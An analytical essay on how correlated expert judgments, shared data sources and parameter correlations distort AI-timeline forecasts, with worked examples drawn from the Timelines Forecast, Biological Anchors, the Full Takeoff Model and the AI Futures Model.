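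### Two forecasting methods with the same data

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) uses two methods to predict when AI will become a superhuman coder. One extends the trend in METR's time horizons. The other forecasts when AI will master RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and then adds the time needed to close the gaps between that benchmark and real work. Lifland's medians were 2027 and 2028, and Jurkovic's were both 2027.

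The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods rely on METR's tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic note that RE-Bench is a small part of the task suite behind the time horizons. They also used time-horizon trends to estimate one of the gaps in the RE-Bench method, and performance on METR's suite to estimate another. The one clearly separate source is SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, but they took its trend from METR's report as well. Both methods therefore rest on two collections of tasks, both analysed by METR. In December 2025 the AI Futures Model again started from METR's time horizons, so it models much the same data better but doesn't add a third source.

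If METR's tasks are tidier than real work, all of these forecasts share the resulting error. Lifland tried to allow for this. He thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of six months on real tasks timed with the best people, but ten years on tasks like METR's timed in METR's way. This twentyfold allowance adds 4.3 doublings, or 19 months at his median doubling time of 4.5 months. The correction is sensible, but it is a judgment, and an error in it would shift the forecast without worsening the fit to the available data.

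Forecasters who share data can still reach different answers. Forecasters from FutureSearch used the RE-Bench method and the same distribution as Lifland for when AI would master the benchmark, but their median was 2032 because they expected the remaining gaps to take longer to close. Their errors are correlated with Lifland's, but c is below 1.

### Experts can be too optimistic and too cautious at once

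Economists and machine-learning experts agreed to within one percentage point about how much time AI would save the developers in METR's first trial, and both groups overestimated the savings by almost 60 percentage points.

Experts have also erred in the other direction. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

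Both errors may have occurred because AI improves at well-defined tests faster than people expect but takes longer than they expect to become useful in complicated work. Two cases with different experts can't establish this, but they are a reason not to correct all of a panel's answers in the same direction. A modeller who learned from benchmark questions that experts are too cautious, and then raised the experts' estimates of uplift, could make those estimates worse. Seed questions therefore need to cover the same kind of quantity as the parameter, or they may reveal a bias opposite to the one in the experts' estimates of the parameter.

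### Finding copies and looking further afield

The easiest remedy is to ask every expert and check in every paper where each number came from, then count estimates with the same origin as one. Suppose a modeller has collected five values of ρ. Three are −0.4 and come from the same manufacturing study, and the others are −0.15 and 0. The average of all five is −0.27, which with equal weights on labour and compute limits the speed-up from extra labour to 13 times. Counting the three copies once changes the average to −0.18 and the limit to 44 times.

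People often adjust the numbers they borrow, which makes copies harder to count. Forethought's r of 1.2, for example, is a measured value of 1.4 with five adjustments, each made for its own reason. The modeller can treat the measurement and the adjustments as separate evidence, and count the measurement only once. Copies can also be hard to identify because experts may have forgotten, or never known, where a number came from.

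Recruiting experts from separate communities can help more than enlarging a panel. Suppose c is 0.6 within a community and 0.1 between communities. Six experts from each of two communities are then worth 2.6 independent experts, while 12 from a single community are worth 1.6. Two experts, one from each community, are worth 1.8, which is more than an unlimited number from a single community. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result by Hogarth (1978), who found that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals available.

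The advantage disappears if the outsiders know too little. If the outsider's error variance is twice the insider's, a simple average of the pair is worth only 1.2 insiders. In AI research, the people furthest from the modelling community may never have run a large experiment. The best outsiders to ask are probably researchers at AI companies who don't follow the forecasting debate, or specialists in fields such as chip design who can judge a particular analogy.

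Organisers can also withhold earlier answers and model outputs until the experts have given their own. Protocols that begin with private answers already do part of this. Organisers should keep those first answers even if they use the revised ones, because agreement after discussion doesn't show how many experts reached the conclusion independently. This matters most for versions of Delphi that stop when the experts agree. However, organisers can't make anyone forget a published forecast, and most people qualified to estimate these parameters have read several. Withholding information for the whole exercise would also prevent experts from correcting mistakes, such as a misread question.

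### Widening the range

When the sources still share errors after all this, the modeller has to widen the combined distribution. The usual standard error divides the spread of the answers by √n. It is therefore too small for two reasons, because the spread misses the shared error and because averaging doesn't reduce it. The correction is to multiply it by

√[(1 + (n−1)c) / (1−c)]

For 12 experts and a c of 0.6, this is √19, or about 4.4.

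Suppose 12 estimates of r have a median of 1.2 and a standard deviation of a factor of 2, and their errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. If the errors were independent, the chance that r is above 1 would be 82%. With the same estimates and a c of 0.6, it would be 58%.

The correction needs a value for c, which the answers can't provide. Seed questions give only a rough estimate. With 16 of them, a measured correlation of 0.6 between two experts' errors is compatible with anything from about 0.15 to 0.84. At those two values, a panel of 12 is equivalent to 4.5 and 1.2 independent experts. Averaging over the many pairs in a large panel narrows the range somewhat. A modeller without such data can run the calculation for several values of c and report how much the conclusion changes. Widening the distribution also doesn't move its centre, so if the whole panel leans one way,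 the most likely value will still be wrong.

### When agreement is good evidence

Experts may also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. This is consistent with the formula, because the effective number measures how many times more informative the panel is than one of its members, not how accurate that member is. Ten economists who calculate the growth of transistor counts from the same records will give nearly identical answers and share almost all of their errors. Asking all ten is about as informative as asking one, which is enough if that economist has those records.

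In *Belief Dependence*, a philosophical paper on how to weigh other people's opinions, Barnett argues that the weight of experts' agreement depends on whether one should have expected them to reach the same conclusion. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one of them holding it alone. By this standard, the match between Lifland's two forecasting methods is weak evidence, because anyone who knew that both used METR's tasks could have expected similar dates. A match between r for chess and r for computer vision would have been stronger evidence, since the two studies measure research effort differently, but their central estimates fall on opposite sides of 1.

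Discounting agreement too heavily is also a mistake. If the true c is 0.1 and a modeller assumes 0.6, a panel worth 5.7 independent experts counts as only 1.6, and the combined range will be much too wide. The modeller has to judge the quality of the evidence the experts share. For the growth of transistor counts, that evidence is a long record of direct measurements. For ρ, much of it is a study of factories, and for r in computer vision, it is a single growth rate, so agreement about those two values should add very little confidence.

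## How errors in the inputs pass into a model's results

A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times, drawing a new value for every parameter each time. The share of runs with a given outcome is the forecast probability of that outcome. Epoch AI used 10,000 draws for the Full Takeoff Model.

Suppose a modeller wants to estimate the chance that r is above 1 and is unsure only about λ and β. Both are lognormal, with medians of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β and a log standard deviation of 0.3, so about two thirds of the draws for each are within a factor of 1.35 of its median. One draw might give λ = 0.71 and β = 0.44, which makes r about 1.6, and the next might give λ = 0.52 and β = 0.61, which makes r about 0.85. If the modeller draws λ and β independently, r is above 1 in about 67% of runs.

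This example is simple enough to solve without a computer. If c is the correlation between the errors in λ and β on a logarithmic scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

chance that r > 1 = Φ( ln(0.6/0.5) / (0.3 · √(2(1−c))) )

### Random error and bias

Random error in the inputs widens the result. If both log standard deviations double to 0.6, the median of r stays at 1.2, but the mean rises from 1.3 to 1.7 because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. The 90% range grows from 0.6–2.4 to 0.3–4.9, and the chance that r is above 1 falls to 59%. Noisier inputs move that chance towards 50%, and the modeller can see the extra uncertainty in the output.

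Bias in an input shifts the result without widening its range. Suppose the modeller's source overstates β by 25%, so that the median is 0.625 instead of 0.5. With independent draws, the chance that r is above 1 falls from 67% to 46%. A reader can't detect the error from the output, because the range of r is as wide as before relative to its median. More runs only reduce the sampling error around 46%, from one percentage point with 10,000 runs to a tenth of a point with a million.

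A mistake in the code behaves the same way, because every run contains it. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to let the speed-up from AI grow gradually between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. With a speed-up of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the halfway value should have been 1.87. The code gave 3.06 because it left out a step that subtracts 1 from each speed-up and adds it back after the calculation. They later estimated that the mistake had moved their median by about nine months.

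A parameter that the modeller enters as a single number adds no spread to the model's results, however uncertain it is. In the accelerating version of Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon model of April 2025, each doubling of the horizon takes exactly 10% less time than the one before. By contrast, Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon that a superhuman coder needs runs from one month to 1,200 years.

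If the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, then without help from AI it takes 28 months to reach a one-month horizon and 41 months to reach a 1,200-year horizon. If every doubling took 4.5 months, those two dates would be 62 months apart instead of 13. The assumed acceleration therefore hides most of the effect that uncertainty about the target horizon would have on the forecast date. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before instead of 10%, reaching a ten-year horizon would take 51 months instead of 37, but no run included that possibility.

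### Parameters that move together

Drawing λ and β independently is often wrong. Only the ratio λ/β can be estimated from steady growth, so a fit with a higher λ needs a proportionally higher β to reproduce the same history, and the errors in the two parameters are then positively correlated.

In the fit by Erdil and colleagues to the American economy, the errors in λ and β were strongly correlated. The standard error was about 62% of the estimate for λ and 46% for β, but only 24% for their ratio, r. If the errors in λ and β were independent, the standard error of r would be about 77%. By the usual approximation for the error of a ratio, a standard error of 24% implies that the correlation between the two errors, c, is about 0.94. A modeller who copied λ and β from the study with their standard errors and drew them independently would make the standard error of r about three times too large.

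In the two-parameter example, correlation has these effects:

| Correlation between the errors in λ and β | 90% range of r | Chance that r > 1 | Chance if β is overstated by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = −0.8 | 0.5 to 3.1 | 63% | 47% |
| c = 0 | 0.6 to 2.4 | 67% | 46% |
| c = +0.8 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 83% | 41% |

When λ and β are positively correlated, a high λ usually comes with a high β, so r varies less. This raises the chance that r exceeds 1 if the median of r is above 1, and lowers it if the median is below 1. The correlation also makes bias in the inputs matter more. Overstating β by 25% lowers the chance by 21 percentage points when the draws are independent, but by 42 points when the correlation c is +0.8.

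The correlation can also be negative. Someone who is optimistic about automated research may choose both a high λ and a low β, and someone sceptical may do the opposite. If the modeller is mostly uncertain about which of them to believe, c is negative and the range of r widens.

Other parameters depend on each other because of how modellers choose them. *Takeoff speeds update*, a rerun of the Full Takeoff Model with newer data, keeps the returns to software research at 1.25. It sets the growth of research inputs at 2.4-fold a year to match Epoch AI's estimate that software efficiency triples each year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. A user who raised the returns to 2 and changed nothing else would get almost sixfold progress a year instead of the intended threefold. To keep progress at threefold, the user would also have to lower input growth to 1.7-fold a year.

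AI Futures Project describes how Kokotajlo ran into the same problem when he tested his own forecast. When he assumed steady exponential growth in time horizons instead of accelerating growth, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. But he doubted that he should keep his other parameters fixed. Someone who believes in steady growth probably also interprets long time horizons differently, and so has a different estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs.

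### Correlations that modellers impose

The AI Futures Project deliberately correlated the parameters for how quickly AI's coding improves with those for how quickly its research taste improves. This seems reasonable, since the same training methods could help with both. The correlation affects the chance of the most extreme scenarios, in which AI arrives early and then improves very fast.

In 17% of all the group's simulations, improving taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take at most about 0.7 times as long as the last. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share is 35%. Multiplying the chance of a 2027 arrival by the overall 17% would therefore understate the chance of both outcomes by about half.

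The link between early arrival and fast takeoff is partly an assumption rather than a finding. Some of it also arises because certain parameters speed up research both before and after coding is automated. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real. He suggests that a late arrival could lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated vast computing power by then.

Correlation between parameters can widen or narrow the spread of a result, depending on how the parameters enter the model. Positive correlation narrows the spread of a ratio such as λ/β but widens that of a sum. Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmark method adds up the months needed to close a series of gaps between a test and real work. They sampled the sizes of the gaps with a positive correlation, because an obstacle that makes one capability hard to achieve probably affects others.

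Six of Lifland's gaps have lognormal distributions, with medians that add up to 24.5 months. If the six were perfectly correlated, their percentiles would add up too, and there would be a 10% chance of a total below 4.3 months and a 10% chance of one above 151 months. If they were independent, the chance of a total below 4.3 months would be at most 3%, because all six gaps would have to be small by coincidence.

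### How new inputs moved the Full Takeoff Model

*Takeoff speeds update* shows which inputs made the Full Takeoff Model's date for full automation earlier. It changes two groups of these inputs, separately and together.

| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Growth of compute and software | Late 2034 |
| Effective compute needed for full automation | 2032 |
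| Both | Late 2028 |

The first change raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. The second lowered the effective compute needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000. After considering faster and slower scenarios, the author gives an overall estimate of 2030.

The two changes save about five and eight years separately, but only 11 together. If growth is 2.5-fold a year, a 5,000-fold lower requirement saves a little over nine years, while at 12-fold a year it saves less than three and a half. The simulation's figures differ because its growth isn't constant, but the savings overlap for the same reason. The effect of an error in one input depends on the values of the others, so a modeller can't convert each error into years separately and add them up.

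The two changes aren't equally well supported. The growth rates come from Epoch AI's data, but the lower requirement depends on the author's estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The author admits that this estimate is hard to base on measurements. Most of the revision could therefore be right and the date still be wrong by several years.

### One biased growth rate in *Biological Anchors*

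Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and then forecast when developers would have that much. Her central date was in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) considers about twenty years too late. The blog attributes most of the error to one input, the growth of software efficiency. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Errors in growth rates compound, so after ten years this one understates software efficiency by a factor of about 4,300.

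Cotra relied mainly on OpenAI's 16-month halving time for image recognition, which is equivalent to growth of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate because she thought progress would be faster on a narrow benchmark than towards transformative AI. If the true rate is 200% a year, OpenAI's figure accounts for about two thirds of the error on a logarithmic scale, and her adjustment, though sensible, added the rest.

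Cotra said she had spent less time on software progress than on the model's other main inputs. The model's range didn't reflect that doubt, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Astral Codex Ten cites Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that the model treated important variables such as software progress as single values. With a wide distribution for software progress, Cotra's median might still have been too late, but the model would have given early dates a higher probability.

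### The move from *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

Lifland and Jurkovic revised their forecast soon after publication. In May 2025, Lifland changed both of his models in response to feedback, and one median moved from 2027 to 2029 and the other from 2028 to 2030.

The larger revision was the shift of three to five years in December. The five-year figure comes from comparing the two models using Lifland's median parameters and accelerating time horizons. The superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the old model and December 2031 in the new one. AI Futures Project divides the difference as follows.

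| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute limits research | About 1 year |
| Updated parameter estimates | About 1 year |

Updated parameters account for about a fifth of the shift, or two fifths if the projections of compute and staff also count as inputs. More than half of the parameter share, 0.6 years, came from the observation that AI's 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old median parameters implied. The group notes that this leaves out one recent model's strong result on the 50% horizon.

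The rest of the shift came from the equations. Under the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. The idea production function gives that result only if β is 0, which means improvements never get harder to find. The group hadn't realised it was assuming that β was 0. β was not among the listed parameters, so a Monte Carlo simulation over them could not have varied it.

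### Checks on the inputs

A reader can ask a modeller to publish the joint distribution of the parameters, or the list of draws. A table with a separate range for each parameter doesn't show whether high values of λ came with high values of β. With the draws, anyone can measure the correlation and test how removing it changes the result.

Another check is to leave out each source in turn and recalculate the result, which shows how far the conclusion depends on any single study. Suppose the median β of 0.5 is the geometric mean of estimates from three studies (0.4, 0.5 and 0.625). With independent draws and the same spread, dropping the lowest estimate reduces the chance that r is above 1 from 67% to 57%, and dropping the highest raises it to 76%.

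Leaving out one source at a time can't detect an error that is present in every version of the estimate. *Biological Anchors* combined several guesses about the compute that transformative AI needs. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, and removing all but the most plausible one barely changes the forecast date. But every version used the same biased rate of software progress, so a reader who ran only this test would have been falsely reassured.

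Modellers can also test whether the inputs imply a plausible current rate of progress. If research effort triples each year and progress is steady, software efficiency grows by a factor of 3^r a year. Suppose the modeller is confident that the true factor is between 2 and 10. In the two-parameter example, about 16% of the independent draws fall outside this range, compared with 0.2% of the draws with c = +0.8. Discarding the draws outside this range also makes the remaining values of λ and β positively correlated, which recovers some of the information lost by drawing them independently.

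The original settings of the Full Takeoff Model look doubtful when compared with the AI systems of 2024. They assume that full automation takes 10^36 effective operations and 1% automation takes 10^30. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that the best systems of 2024 had used about 10^27, so under these settings they should have been far from automating 1% of research tasks, but the author thought they could already automate more than that. The updated settings have a problem too, because they imply that the AI models of 2025 could automate about 20% of research tasks. The author calls this jump an artefact of the curve that links compute to automation.

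### Results for each expert

Pooling each parameter separately can produce combinations that no expert believes. Suppose one expert gives λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, and another gives λ = 0.4 and β = 0.3. Both expect progress to accelerate, since r = λ/β is 1.6 for the first and about 1.3 for the second. If each run draws λ and β independently from the two experts' answers, about a quarter of the runs combine λ = 0.4 with β = 0.5. In those runs r is 0.8 and progress slows down, which neither expert predicted. Running the model once with each expert's full set of answers avoids this problem.

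Real forecasters' answers to different questions are correlated. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that this needn't happen, because someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks but think that benchmarks reveal little about human-level AI. A modeller can't tell these views apart after averaging the answers to each question.

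Reporting results separately for each group also shows how much of a forecast's range comes from disagreement between people. When Hadshar ran Epoch AI's model separately with superforecasters' and experts' inputs, the medians were 13 years apart. A single run on the pooled inputs would have given one date and a wide range without showing this gap.

The results need clear labels, however. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had presented the default output of its website as Kokotajlo's view, although that output used Lifland's parameters. Some had also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. These can differ a lot in a skewed distribution. With independent draws in the two-parameter example, the most likely value of r is 1.0, the median is 1.2 and the average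 is 1.3. Someone who compared the most likely value in one report with the median in another would see a change even if both reports used the same distribution.

### Adjusting the output by judgment

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project adjust their model's output to reach their final forecasts. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. But he raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but gave more weight to both very early and very late dates.

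An adjustment can correct a bias if the reason for the adjustment is missing from the model. One of Lifland's reasons for a faster takeoff was that AI could automate chip design and production, which the model leaves out, so he was adding new information. Another was that companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute. The inputs may already reflect this, because the model's ρ comes from researchers' estimates of how they would work with more or less compute. If those researchers allowed for such a switch, Lifland counted it twice.

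Using intuitions about dates also risks counting the same evidence twice. Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, partly because AI agents had improved so much at coding over the previous year. The model already extrapolates METR's time horizons, which measure much of the same progress. He mostly followed the model instead of his intuition, which limited the double counting.

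The two-parameter example shows how much counting a doubt twice can distort a result. Suppose the modeller suspects that the data understate how quickly ideas get harder to find, and so raises β by 25%. This lowers the chance that r is above 1 from 67% to 46%, which divides the odds by 2.3. If the modeller then divides the odds by 2.3 again because of the same doubt, the chance falls to 27%.

The best argument for adjusting the output is Lifland's experience with the earlier model. The model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he chose 2030 because he suspected unknown errors. Several errors turned up, and correcting them moved the model's date later. In December 2025, he therefore thought his own figure looked more accurate than the model's. But the superhuman coder hadn't arrived by then, so this judgment rests on comparing forecasts.

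More recent evidence gives less support to the adjustment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. That scenario, published in April 2025, placed the superhuman coder about two years later. At the observed pace, it would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028, earlier than both the model's date and Lifland's. Progress may not keep that pace, but correcting real errors in one direction can move an estimate further from the truth if errors in the other direction remain.

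By August 2026, AI Futures Project had moved some of its judgment into the model. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each author assigns a weight to each of three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder, and the model combines them. Readers can change a weight more easily than an unexplained shift of 18 months. In December 2025, Kokotajlo let revenue trends influence his overall view when the model did not include them. If he now gave revenue weight in the model and also adjusted the result for it, he would count the same evidence twice. Modellers can guard against this by publishing the unadjusted result and listing, beside each reason for an adjustment, any input that already reflects that reason.
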